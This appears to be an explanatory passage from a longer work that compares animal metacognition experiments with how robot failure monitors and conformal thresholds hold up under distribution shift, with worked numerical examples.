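A robot that reports low confidence may have detected a weakness in its plan, or it may only have learned that tasks in dim rooms often fail. Psychologists who study metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking, face a similar ambiguity when an animal opts out of a difficult test. Animals can't describe their doubts as people can, so researchers have to infer what the animals are monitoring from the choices they make.

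### A dolphin with three paddles

*The Cognitive Architecture of Uncertainty* (Smith, Jackson and Church, 2019) describes the first such experiment, which the psychologist J. David Smith and five co-workers published in 1995. On half the trials, a bottlenose dolphin named Natua heard a 2,100 Hz tone and had to touch one paddle. On the other half, he heard a lower tone, between 1,200 and 2,099 Hz, and had to touch another. A third paddle let him skip the trial, much like the reject option in a classifier. Skipping earned no fish, but the next trial was easy.

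The dolphin Natua easily recognised tones well below 2,100 Hz, but he began to confuse them with the 2,100 Hz tone at about 2,080 Hz, his threshold. He skipped trials most often near 2,085 Hz. People who took a similar test also skipped mainly the trials near their threshold.

On some trials Natua swam slowly, waggled his head or worked his jaw. Observers who didn't know the pitch of the tones rated this hesitation, and their ratings rose and fell with pitch in the same pattern as his use of the third paddle.

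### Monkeys and rats that could decline a test

Natua had all three paddles in front of him when he heard the tone, so he could have reacted to the tone itself rather than to his own uncertainty. In 2001, Robert Hampton published an experiment in which rhesus monkeys had to decide whether to take a memory test before they saw it. Hampton's *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* and Crystal and Foote's *Metacognition in animals* describe the experiment. A monkey saw a clip-art picture on a touchscreen and then waited, in some trials for more than a minute. It could then decline the test or take it, which meant finding the same picture among others. A correct answer earned a peanut and a wrong one earned nothing. Declining always earned an ordinary food pellet, which the monkeys liked less. On a third of the trials, the monkey had to take the test.

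The monkeys declined the test more often after long delays, and they were more accurate on the tests they chose than on those they had to take. An animal that declined at random would be equally accurate on both. On some trials Hampton showed no picture at the start, so the monkeys had nothing to remember, and they declined the vast majority of these tests.

In *Metacognition in the Rat*, Foote and Crystal (2007) used a similar design with sounds. Three rats heard a noise and had to press one lever if it was short and another if it was long. According to Scientific American's *Rat-Think*, the short noises lasted 2 to 3.6 seconds and the long ones 4.4 to 8 seconds. Before the levers became available, a rat could poke its nose into one hole to take the test or another to decline. A correct answer earned six pellets, a wrong answer earned none, and declining earned three. The rats declined more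 often when the noise was close to the boundary between short and long. On these difficult noises, they were least accurate when they could not decline the test.

The payoffs make the rats' behaviour harder to interpret. A rat that guesses between two levers earns three pellets on average, the same as it gets for declining. Declining could make a rat's food supply steadier but couldn't increase it unless the rat did worse than chance. The rats may have declined because they disliked the gamble.

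### How an animal could do this without judging itself

Natua may simply have learned which tones brought few rewards. He often made mistakes on tones near 2,085 Hz, so he could have learned to touch the third paddle when he heard one, just as he had learned to touch the "low" paddle at 1,500 Hz. He would need to remember tones and rewards for this, but not have any information about his own state.

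Smith and colleagues reply that the tones near the threshold were too similar for this. The 2,085 Hz and 2,100 Hz tones differ by less than 1%, and Natua heard successive tones about a minute apart. If he couldn't tell them apart, he could hardly have learned a separate response to the lower one.

But an animal may not need to learn anything about difficult stimuli. In *The comparative study of metacognition* (2008), Smith and three co-workers examined this possibility with a mathematical model. Each response has a strength, and the animal makes the strongest one. In the rat experiment, "short" is strongest for the shortest noise and gets weaker as the noises get longer, while "long" does the opposite. Declining has the same moderate strength for every noise because it has always earned some food.

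The table applies the model to eight noises, numbered from shortest to longest, using invented values. An answer loses 30% of its strength with each step, and declining has a strength of 0.40.

| Noise, as the rat hears it | Strength of "short" | Strength of "long" | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.08 | Short |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.17 | Short |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.24 | Decline |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.34 | Decline |
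| 6 | 0.17 | 0.49 | Long |
| 8 | 0.08 | 1.00 | Long |

The simulated rat declines the middle noises because both answers are weak there.

The model can also explain why animals do better on tests they choose to take. Suppose noise 4, which is short, sounds like noise 3 on 40% of trials and like noises 4, 5 and 6 on 20% each. A rat that has to answer is right when it hears 3 or 4, which is 60% of trials. A rat that may decline does so when it hears 4 or 5. It is then right only when it hears 3, which is 67% of the trials it answers. If noise 1 never sounds like a middle noise, the option to decline doesn't change accuracy on that noise. The advantage therefore appears only on difficult noises, as it did with the real rats.

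Crystal and Foote accept that the model applies to their own rats, and they extend it to Hampton's monkeys. In their account, a monkey's memory of the picture fades during the delay, and its tendency to take the test weakens too, until declining becomes the stronger response. When Hampton showed no picture, the monkey's most recent memory came from the previous trial and was weaker still. The monkey would be responding to the strength of its memory without forming a separate judgment about that memory. Crystal and Foote argue that researchers should assume this simpler account until they have evidence it can't explain.

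### What better experiments rule out

Hampton considers three ways an animal could pass these tests without introspection. It could use cues in its surroundings, such as the pitch of a tone. It could use its own behaviour as a cue, for example by learning that trials on which it hesitates tend to end badly. Natua's head-waggling fits this explanation, since he may have hesitated only because he had no ready answer. The last is response competition, in which an animal that knows the answer responds at once, while one that doesn't is slower and so has more time to choose the third option.

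The table gives Hampton's verdict on four experiments, including his own.

| Experiment | Cues in the surroundings | The animal's own behaviour | Response competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin, tones | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Rats, noises | Possible | Unlikely | Ruled out |
| Monkeys, declining a memory test | Ruled out | Unlikely | Ruled out |
| Monkeys, betting after the answer | Ruled out | Possible | Ruled out |

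He considers introspection possible in all four, but thinks researchers can establish it only by excluding the alternatives.

If an animal must decide whether to decline a test before it appears, response competition can't affect the decision, because the animal can't yet give an answer. Hesitation is also an unlikely cue, since there is no test to hesitate over. This timing doesn't rule out Crystal and Foote's fading-memory explanation.

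*Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?* describes the betting experiment by Kornell, Son and Terrace. Monkeys saw six pictures and then had to find one of them among nine. After answering, but before learning whether they were right, they chose one of two icons. The high-confidence icon earned a large reward after a correct answer and nothing after a wrong one. The other icon always earned a small reward. The monkeys chose the high-confidence icon more often after correct answers than after wrong ones.

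The monkeys transferred their betting from tests of perception to this memory test, so they can't have relied on particular pictures. But they also tended to answer more slowly when they were wrong, and a monkey could learn to bet low after any slow answer. Later work by Cai and colleagues, described in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* (Subias, Katsu and Yamada, 2024), makes this explanation less likely. Their monkeys used response time as a cue only when the researchers disrupted part of the prefrontal cortex.

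In a 2006 experiment, Smith and co-workers delayed feedback to make it harder for monkeys to connect each outcome with the pattern that had caused it and learn which patterns tended to bring poor outcomes. The monkeys judged whether a pattern of dots was sparse or dense, or chose an uncertain response. After every four trials, they received all their rewards, followed by all their penalties, each a 20-second wait with a buzzer. One monkey still used the uncertain response most near the boundary between sparse and dense.

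Crystal and Foote object that the uncertain response may still have been rewarded. The same joystick movement had earned the monkeys food in earlier experiments, and skipping a difficult trial helped them avoid a penalty. They simulated a related experiment in which the uncertain response earned nothing directly. The simulated animal got the most food per minute when it had a moderate tendency to skip, because it spent less time waiting out penalties. Delayed feedback therefore rules out simple learning about individual patterns as an explanation, but it doesn't rule out every benefit of skipping.

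Smith and colleagues reply that such models are too flexible, because they could also fit the choices of a person who was plainly aware of being unsure. This is a good reason not to treat a close fit as proof of simple learning. It also means the choices alone can't settle the question.

They consider another experiment more informative, in which macaques judged the density of dots while remembering something else. The extra memory task sharply reduced the macaques' uncertain responses but left their "sparse" and "dense" responses largely unchanged. Smith and colleagues infer that the uncertain response needs working memory, which a well-practised habit does not. The uncertain response may instead have been the weakest of the three and so the easiest to disrupt.

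### Being unsure and knowing it

The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts that animals respond sensibly to uncertainty but doubts that they need metacognition to do so. According to Crystal and Foote, his argument distinguishes thoughts about the world from thoughts about one's own thoughts. A monkey might think "that picture may be the right one", which is about the picture, without thinking "I am not sure which picture is right", which is about the monkey's own mind.

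Subias and colleagues describe a later version by Carruthers and Williams, in which an animal may avoid a test because it judges the choice risky or feels anxious when it has no good answer. The rats fit this account well, since they gave up a gamble that was worth the same on average as the certain reward. An animal that looks for missing information might likewise act out of curiosity, without knowing that it lacks the information.

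Better controls can't easily answer this argument. They can show that an animal's choice depends on an internal state, but that state could be anxiety or a weak memory. The developmental psychologist Josef Perner makes the related point that behaviour seldom distinguishes being in a state from knowing that one is in it.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Subias and colleagues distinguish declarative metacognition, which requires concepts such as "belief" and "know", from procedural metacognition, in which feelings of confidence or doubt guide behaviour. Many researchers attribute only the procedural kind to monkeys, and some question whether it should count as metacognition. Young children can show the procedural kind before the declarative kind. *Three‐year‐old Children Make Explicit Metacognitive Judgments* cites evidence that toddlers and even infants ask for help selectively,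 although explicit judgments about one's own knowledge develop later.

### Which animals pass?

Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes. Hampton concluded in 2009 that simpler mechanisms could explain many of the results, but in 2019 he wrote that some of the evidence from monkeys appears to reflect introspection of private mental states.

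Part of the evidence comes from a test that needs little training. An experimenter hides food in one of several opaque tubes, sometimes in view of the animal and sometimes behind a screen. The animal can bend down and look through the tubes before choosing. Apes and rhesus monkeys look more often when they haven't seen where the food went. When looking takes more effort, apes look less, mainly when they have already seen where the food went.

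Capuchin monkeys do less well. They have looked into transparent tubes, where the food was already visible, and into bent tubes, where they couldn't see anything useful. When looking took more effort, they looked less, whether or not they needed to. Lemurs showed no sign of metacognition in the one study that tested them, but Subias and colleagues caution that the test may not have suited lemurs.

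The evidence for rats is also mixed. In *Rats adaptively seek information to accommodate a lack of information*, rats looked behind them much more often when a task required information from there than when it didn't. In *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking*, none of four rats looked for information adaptively before a test, but four animals are too few to show that rats can't do this.

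### Signals in the brain

Recordings from neurons show that the brain carries information about how likely a choice is to be correct. In 2008, Adam Kepecs and co-workers published recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex of rats that had just classified a mixture of odours and were waiting for a reward. Some neurons fired differently after right and wrong choices even when the mixture was the same.

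A year later, Roozbeh Kiani and Michael Shadlen described neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys as they judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. On some trials, the monkeys could take a smaller but certain reward instead. The neurons' activity normally indicated the direction the monkey was about to choose, but it stayed at an intermediate level when the monkey took the certain reward. This is evidence for an internal signal of confidence. It also fits Crystal and Foote's view, because the same activity could guide both the answer and the decision to opt out.

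Subias and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers temporarily deactivated parts of monkeys' frontal cortex. The monkeys remembered as well as before but became worse at judging whether their answers were right. A fading memory can't explain this by itself, so the judgment must need some further process, although that process might only weigh the strength of the memory against the reward for opting out.

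In another experiment, researchers used magnetic stimulation to disrupt a monkey's memory without changing the pictures. The monkey still declined tests appropriately, so it can't have relied on what was on the screen.

Monkeys sometimes use misleading cues to judge their own memory. In a memory test with high- and low-contrast pictures, the contrast affected their confidence but not their accuracy. People make similar mistakes. Subias and colleagues question whether researchers should rule out metacognition whenever an animal uses an external cue, since people may also use such cues to judge their own knowledge.

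### How researchers score people's confidence

People can improve their accuracy by leaving out answers they doubt. *Dolphins on the Witness Stand* (Goldsmith and Koriat, 2003) reports that people who could withhold answers in memory tests were substantially more accurate in the answers they gave than people who had to answer every question. With stronger incentives for accuracy, they withheld more answers and were even more accurate.

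How well this works depends on two separate properties of a person's confidence. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Metacognitive bias is a general tendency to be more or less confident, regardless of whether the answers are right. Suppose three people each answer 100 questions, get 70 right, and mark every answer "sure" or "unsure".

| | "Sure" among 70 right answers | "Sure" among 30 wrong answers | Total "sure" |
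|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 56 (80%) | 6 (20%) | 62 |
| Ben | 67 (96%) | 15 (50%) | 82 |
| Carl | 42 (60%) | 18 (60%) | 60 |

Ana and Carl say "sure" about equally often, so their bias is similar, but Carl is just as likely to be right when he says "sure" as when he doesn't. Ben's sensitivity is close to Ana's, and his figures are roughly what hers would be if she needed less evidence before saying "sure". If Ben gave percentages instead and they averaged 85%, he would be overconfident by 15 points, which is a calibration error.

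A score that mixes the two properties can mislead. Counting how often each person is sure of a right answer or unsure of a wrong one gives Ana 80, Ben 82 and Carl 54. Someone who always said "sure" would score 70 and seem to know themselves better than Carl, although neither can tell a right answer from a wrong one.

Measures of sensitivity alone, such as the AUROC, have another problem. They tend to be higher when the task is easier, because the evidence for right answers is then stronger. Researchers therefore also measure how well someone does the task itself. In a test with high and low tones, this measure is

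d′ = z(share of high tones called "high") − z(share of low tones called "high"),

where z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A listener who calls 84% of the high tones and 16% of the low tones "high" has a d′ of 1 − (−1) = 2.

Meta-d′ expresses the quality of her confidence on the same scale as d′. It is the d′ that an ideal listener, whose confidence uses all the evidence behind each answer, would need to produce her pattern of confidence. Suppose she is sure of 45% of her right answers and 22% of her wrong ones. An ideal listener with a d′ of 2 who was sure of 45% of right answers would be sure of only about 7% of wrong ones. An ideal listener with a d′ of 1 could match both of her figures, so her meta-d′ is 1.

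Dividing meta-d′ by d′ gives her metacognitive efficiency, 0.5. A second listener with the same confidence figures but a d′ of 1 would have an efficiency of 1. He is worse at recognising the tones, but he makes full use of what he hears when judging his confidence. The calculation assumes that the evidence follows bell curves. The ratio can exceed 1 if someone gets new evidence after answering, for instance by noticing a mistake.

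The difference between bias and sensitivity also matters for animals. Capuchins seldom use the uncertain response, which could mean that they can't detect their own uncertainty or that they don't mind taking risks. When Beran and co-workers changed the rewards, capuchins used it more often on trials where they were less likely to succeed, though still not very often. Bias may therefore explain part of their earlier failure. *When does metacognition evolve in the opt-out paradigm?* (Watson, 2024) treats bias and sensitivity as separate traits in a model of how metacognition evolves.

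### What counts as monitoring one's own state

Hampton sets four conditions for metacognition in a broad sense. The animal must do a task that researchers can score, and its performance must vary. It must also do something else that could reflect monitoring, such as declining a trial, and that behaviour must correlate with its performance. Natua met all four conditions, but so would an animal that had only learned to avoid certain tones.

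To show that an animal monitors its own state, researchers need evidence that cues in the scene can't provide. The experiments suggest several tests:

- **Same scene, different accuracy.** Confidence should differ between right and wrong answers to the same stimulus, as the activity of the rats' neurons did.
- **A change inside the animal only.** Confidence should fall when researchers weaken a memory without changing anything the animal can see.
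- **Immediate transfer.** The animal should use the response correctly with new stimuli and new kinds of test, before it has had time to learn which ones pay badly.
- **No help from its own behaviour.** It should be able to judge before the test appears, or without relying on how slowly it answered.
- **Separate disruption.** Researchers should be able to impair the judgment without impairing the task, which suggests that the judgment involves an additional process.

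No single test can show that an animal monitors its own uncertainty. An animal whose confidence varies when the stimulus stays the same might be reacting to how slowly it responds, and so might one that transfers its confidence response to new tests. None of the tests rules out Carruthers's explanation, that an animal could pass them all by acting on a feeling of anxiety.

Hampton also suggests comparing the subject with an outside observer. A friend can use your training and the question's likely difficulty to predict, about as well as you can, whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology. But if a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you can try to recall it, which the colleague can't do for you. Your access to your own memory gives you an advantage only in the second case. The audit of driving monitors made a similar comparison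 when it tested whether a network's internal activations predicted errors better than its outputs and the car's motion did.

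## How self-assessment holds up when conditions change

Whatever data a monitor reads, it has to learn from past runs which readings tend to come before a failure. Suppose a robot arm has lifted 1,000 ceramic mugs and the next mug is glass. The gripper might hold glass as well as it holds ceramic, or the glass might slip. The 1,000 records would be the same in either case, so a monitor trained on them gives the glass mug the same score, and a confident prediction will be wrong in one of the two cases. Another 1,000 ceramic mugs wouldn't help. The engineer has to add an assumption, for instance that smooth objects of similar weight behave alike, and the prediction is reliable only to the extent that the assumption holds.

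A more modest aim is for the robot to recognise that the mug is unfamiliar and ask for help, but this also requires assumptions.

### The limits of detecting the unfamiliar

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study detectors that learn to recognize unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They call this task learnable if some method, given enough examples, gets arbitrarily close to the best possible detector under every set of conditions considered. The task isn't learnable if every possible set of conditions is allowed.

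One reason is that familiar and unfamiliar situations can look the same. For example, a carton glued to a shelf can look exactly like a loose one. Whether the robot should treat that image as familiar depends on how common glued cartons are, which it can't learn from training data that contains none.

Fang and colleagues prove that detecting unfamiliar inputs can remain unlearnable even when they never overlap with familiar ones. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, the task becomes learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that this is little reassurance in practice.

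In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) looked for assumptions that make OOD detection possible. They also asked whether an engineer could calculate in advance how many examples would be enough in every case those assumptions allow.

| Assumption, besides no overlap | Learnable? | Number of examples known in advance? |
|---|---|---|
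| None | No | No |
| A minimum gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar inputs lie within a region of limited size |
| Familiar or unfamiliar inputs have a smoothly varying density | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| Familiar inputs fill a region without dents or holes | No, with two or more measurements per input | No |
| Such a region, and a continuous density | Yes | No |

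If there is a minimum gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, the detector can accept an input only when the gap and the training data rule out its being unfamiliar. Suppose the robot measures only brightness, every unfamiliar input differs from every familiar one by more than 8 units, and the training images had brightnesses of 40, 50 and 70. The detector can safely accept anything from 32 to 58 and from 62 to 78. It will flag a brightness of 60 until it has a familiar example within 8 units of it.

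These results help explain why detectors often do well on benchmarks, where the unfamiliar pictures tend to be clearly different from the familiar ones. But familiar data alone can't confirm that this difference exists. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Even a detector that caught every unfamiliar input without false alarms would predict failure imperfectly. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, a delivery drone's vision system is less likely to cause a collision by missing a distant bird of an unknown breed than by missing a nearby tree. The drone's monitor therefore has to consider how a mistake will affect the planner's decisions.

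Suppose a robot makes 1,000 runs, 100 of them with unfamiliar objects. It fails on 20 of those 100 runs and on 30 of the 900 familiar ones. A perfect novelty detector would raise 100 alarms, 80 of them unnecessary, and miss 30 of the 50 failures.

The length of a disturbance matters too. If a drone misses an obstacle in 10% of frames, independently each time, the chance of missing it five times in a row is 1 in 100,000. If it flies at night and misses the obstacle in 80% of frames, the chance is about 33%. Sinha and colleagues note that a vision model usually trains on shuffled images from many trips, while a vehicle on a single trip will probably see only one kind of weather. Its errors then come in clusters, which an average error rate doesn't show.

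A robot can also cause the shift itself. Engineers may collect data while a drone flies slowly and cautiously, then use that data to fly it faster. Other aircraft may react differently to the faster drone, making the models of their behaviour unreliable.

### Guarantees for failure predictors

Predicting failure directly avoids the confusion with novelty. Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, developed a way to do this with a limit on the predictor's errors. They train a probability distribution over neural networks and draw a predictor from it. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

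expected error ≤ training error + √[(D + log(2√N / δ)) / (2N)].

N is the number of training environments, and D measures how far training moved the distribution from its starting point. With 10,000 environments, a δ of 1% and a D of 50, the extra term is about 5.5 percentage points. A predictor that is wrong in 5% of training environments would then be guaranteed an error of at most 10.5%. Each complete run counts as one example, so it doesn't matter that the images within a run resemble one another.

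A limit on total errors can be misleading when failures are rare. In one example from Farid and colleagues, the predictor with the fewest errors never predicts a failure once at least 87.5% of runs succeed. They therefore derive separate limits for missed failures and false alarms. These limits need more data, but they hold with high probability for the training set the engineer has, whereas an ordinary conformal guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets.

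The researchers trained their predictors in simulation and then tested them on a real drone and a real arm.

| Test | Guaranteed limit on errors | Errors in simulation | Errors on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, randomly placed obstacles | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, extra obstacles hidden behind others | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Arm grasping mugs, best policy | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
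| Arm grasping mugs, middling policy | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |

The drone's predictor missed no crashes in its 30 real flights. The middling grasping policy slightly exceeded its limit, at 13.3%, which the researchers attribute to the small number of trials and differences between simulation and reality. Small samples can also make a predictor look more accurate than it is. A predictor with a true error rate of 20% would have about a 17% chance of making at most one mistake in 15 flights.

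The guarantee covers new environments only if they are drawn from the same distribution as the training environments. It covers a new arrangement of the same obstacles, but not power lines if the training environments had none. Strictly speaking, it also doesn't cover the move from simulation to a real room.

### How a conformal guarantee weakens

Conformal thresholds depend on a similar assumption. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, show that when it fails, the error rate can move away from its target by at most the total variation distance between the old and new conditions. This distance is the largest difference in any one event's probability between the two.

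Suppose an engineer sets a false alarm rate of 10%, and the distance between old and new successful runs is 0.3. In the worst case, 30 more of every 100 successful runs land above the threshold, and the false alarm rate rises to 40%. The shift could also lower the rate. In either case, the engineer can't work out from the false alarm rate how many failures the monitor now misses.

This limit is hard to use because estimating the distance from samples is impractical, and it is often too pessimistic. If the old scores all fell on even thousandths and the new ones on odd thousandths, the distance would be 1, its maximum, although the scores had hardly changed. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) instead uses the largest gap between the cumulative curves of the old and new scores, which would be tiny in this example. The paper includes a case where the older limit can't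 guarantee anything useful but the newer one supports a 90% guarantee.

### Adjusting the threshold

If only the mix of inputs has changed, an engineer can reweight the old runs. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) weights each calibration score by how much more or less common its input is in the new conditions.

Suppose a robot has 90 successful runs by day and 10 by night, and every night run scored higher than every day run. If the target false alarm rate is 10%, the ordinary threshold is the lowest night score, so a new successful night run has about a 91% chance of setting off an alarm. That is tolerable when only a tenth of the runs are at night, but if the robot moves to a job where half the runs are at night, about 45% of its successful runs will set off false alarms. Reweighting gives each night run nine times the weight of a day run. This raises the threshold to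 the second-highest night score, and the false alarm rate falls to about 9%.

But this new threshold depends almost entirely on ten runs. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a case where one kind of input is about 21 times as common in the new conditions. Limits based on the largest weight then divide the effective size of the calibration set by 21, so 400 examples would count as about 19.

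According to *KMM-CP* (2026), reweighting also assumes that the calibration data includes inputs similar to the new ones and that the relation between input and outcome hasn't changed. If a robot's calibration data includes no night runs, there are none to give more weight when it starts working at night. If its gripper has worn out, the same image may now lead to a different result, and reweighting by image won't correct for that. The engineer must also know or accurately estimate how common each kind of input has become.

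Correia and Louizos choose the weights using unlabelled examples from the new conditions. A system that picks from a list of answers can score each one, which gives a range for the correct answer's score. Their method uses these ranges to bring the old scores closer to the new ones. They tested it on photographs, not robots. The method might suit a system like KnowNo, which picks from a list of possible actions. The arm monitors, however, calibrate on successful runs, so someone would still have to find out which new runs succeeded.

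Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, set the weights in advance, for example by giving recent runs more weight. The possible loss is then

sum of (weight × distance) / (1 + sum of weights),

where each distance measures how much swapping the new run with an old one would change the distribution of the whole record. Suppose the distance is 0.3 for 80 old runs and 0 for 20 recent ones. With equal weights, the false alarm rate could exceed its target by up to 24 percentage points. If the old runs get a tenth of the weight, the figure falls to 8. This works without a model of the shift, but only if the engineer guesses correctly which runs are most like the next one.

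The threshold can also change during use. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust a single parameter as results come in. If the target is for 10% of successful runs to set off an alarm, each false alarm moves the parameter nine steps towards a higher threshold, and each successful run without an alarm moves it one step back. These movements balance at the target rate, which the method reaches over long periods however conditions change.

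However, a long-run average can hide a period of frequent false alarms. A monitor that raises no false alarms in 900 successful runs and then flags each of the next 100 has an average false-alarm rate of 10%. The method also requires the true result of every run. If a person steps in at each alarm, nobody finds out whether the robot would have succeeded.

The calibration method of Podolinsky and colleagues can report that no threshold is suitable, which is sometimes the best response. On new tasks, where the guarantee no longer formally applies, the thresholds it did return met the limit on missed failures in 57 to 90% of cases. The monitor itself also got worse, and calibration can't restore information missing from its output. Its early-detection score fell from 67.8 on familiar tasks to 39.0 on tasks that required a new skill.

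### A real arm in altered scenes

In August 2026, Rajaprakash and colleagues reported a direct test of this problem, comparing SAFE, the detector that reads a policy's internal activations, with SAFECAST, their version of it. The tests used a real Franka arm with new objects and tasks, clutter, different lighting and changed starting positions.

SAFECAST adds altered runs to its training and calibration data. To make them, the researchers put distracting objects in the scene or reworded the instruction, then ran the policy again because the change could affect what the robot did. For the training data, they rejected runs in which the gripper followed nearly the same path as in an existing run.

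The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, averaged over false alarm targets from 10 to 90%.

| Method | π0, real arm | π0-FAST, real arm | π0, simulation | OpenVLA, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict failure | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| SAFECAST, altered training data only | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| SAFECAST, full method | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

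SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four tests and beat a baseline that always raises an alarm in three. On the real arm with π0, the baseline did much better than either detector because about 58% of the runs failed. On a robot that fails in 2% of runs, the baseline's F1 score would be only 0.04. Still, a detector that scores 0.54 when most runs fail is missing many failures or raising many false alarms.

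The averages also include settings that few operators would accept, such as a false alarm target of 90%. At a 10% target with π0 on the real arm, SAFE scored 0.17 and the full SAFECAST method scored 0.30. A monitor that caught only 9% of failures and never raised a false alarm would also score 0.17. SAFECAST with altered training data only scored 0.45. The calibration data had only 14 successful runs in the original scenes and nine in altered ones.

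The paper's ROC-AUC figures can be compared with each other, but not with AUROCs from other work. The usual AUROC requires varying the threshold over its whole range, but the researchers measured only the area under the points produced by their chosen false alarm targets. If the highest target led to false alarms in only 40% of successful runs, the area couldn't exceed 0.40, even for a monitor that caught every failure. The full method scored 0.38 with π0 on the real arm, compared with 0.26 for SAFE, and this doesn't necessarily mean it did worse than guessing, which normally scores 0.5. A monitor that constantly raises alarms scores 0 because it produces the same point at every target, which leaves no area to measure.

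### When the monitor and the policy fail together

A monitor is most useful if it still works when the policy fails. But SAFE reads the policy's own activations, and many other monitors use the same camera as the policy, so one fault can disable both the policy and its monitor.

Suppose a monitor misses 10% of ordinary failures but 80% of those caused by glare, because glare blinds both the monitor and the policy. Glare is rare at the robot's usual site. If the robot moves to a room with large windows, where glare causes more of its failures, the monitor will miss a larger share of them.

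| In 1,000 runs | Usual site | Sunny site |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failures | 19 | 40 |
| Failures caused by glare | 1 | 60 |
| Ordinary failures missed | 1.9 | 4 |
| Glare failures missed | 0.8 | 48 |
| All failures missed | 2.7 of 20 (13.5%) | 52 of 100 (52%) |

With the same monitor, the robot fails five times as often at the sunny site but has 19 times as many undetected failures. The engineer would have struggled to learn this at the usual site, where she would need about 10,000 runs to record ten glare failures.

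A new threshold might not help much. If runs that fail because of glare score about the same as successful ones, any threshold low enough to catch those failures will also flag many successful runs.

### Comparing the remedies

Adding glare to the training data could teach the monitor to recognise it, but someone has to anticipate glare first. Adding more kinds of variation doesn't always help. When Rajaprakash and colleagues added changes in lighting, table surface and grammar in simulation, the results were generally worse than with only distracting objects and reworded instructions. Simulation can still do part of the work. A detector trained in simulation and calibrated on altered real runs had an F1 score of 0.52 on the real arm, compared with 0.48 for one trained and calibrated only on real runs. The researchers acknowledge that performance may still drop when the robot meets a change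 they didn't include.

An independent sensor can catch faults that nobody listed. If the robot at the sunny site also had a force-based monitor that missed 20% of failures whatever the light, the two together would miss about 10 of the 100 failures instead of 52. A second monitor with the same weakness to glare could leave 48 undetected. In Pathak and Krishna's simulations, force readings explained slips far better than images did, which supports the idea. But a force sensor often has nothing to measure until the gripper touches something, and two monitors will usually raise more false alarms than one.

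Sinha and colleagues also suggest checking a learned policy's grasp against one computed by older methods, but they don't test this kind of check. It helps only if the older method doesn't depend on the same washed-out image.

Recalibrating during use can bring the false alarm rate back to its target without anyone identifying the cause of the shift. It is slow, though, because the threshold moves only after the robot has made mistakes in the new conditions. That delay may be acceptable for a robot that folds towels, but if the robot carries hot soup, the first few failures matter more than the average over the next thousand runs.

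Restricting where a robot works can prevent failures that its monitor would miss. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a drone that avoids aggressive manoeuvres where it has little data. Such restrictions are most dependable when they are based on something simple to check, such as map position, time of day or wind speed. After Waymo stopped its freeway service in November 2026, its cars could stay out of closed freeway lanes without having to recognise them. A rule such as "stay out of unfamiliar scenes" still requires the robot to detect which scenes are unfamiliar.

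The robot also needs something safe to do when it reaches the limits of its permitted conditions. A drone that lands whenever its vision becomes unreliable may come down on a busy road. Because a change in the weather or a power cut can affect a whole fleet at once, a fallback that works for one robot may not work for hundreds, as the San Francisco blackout showed.
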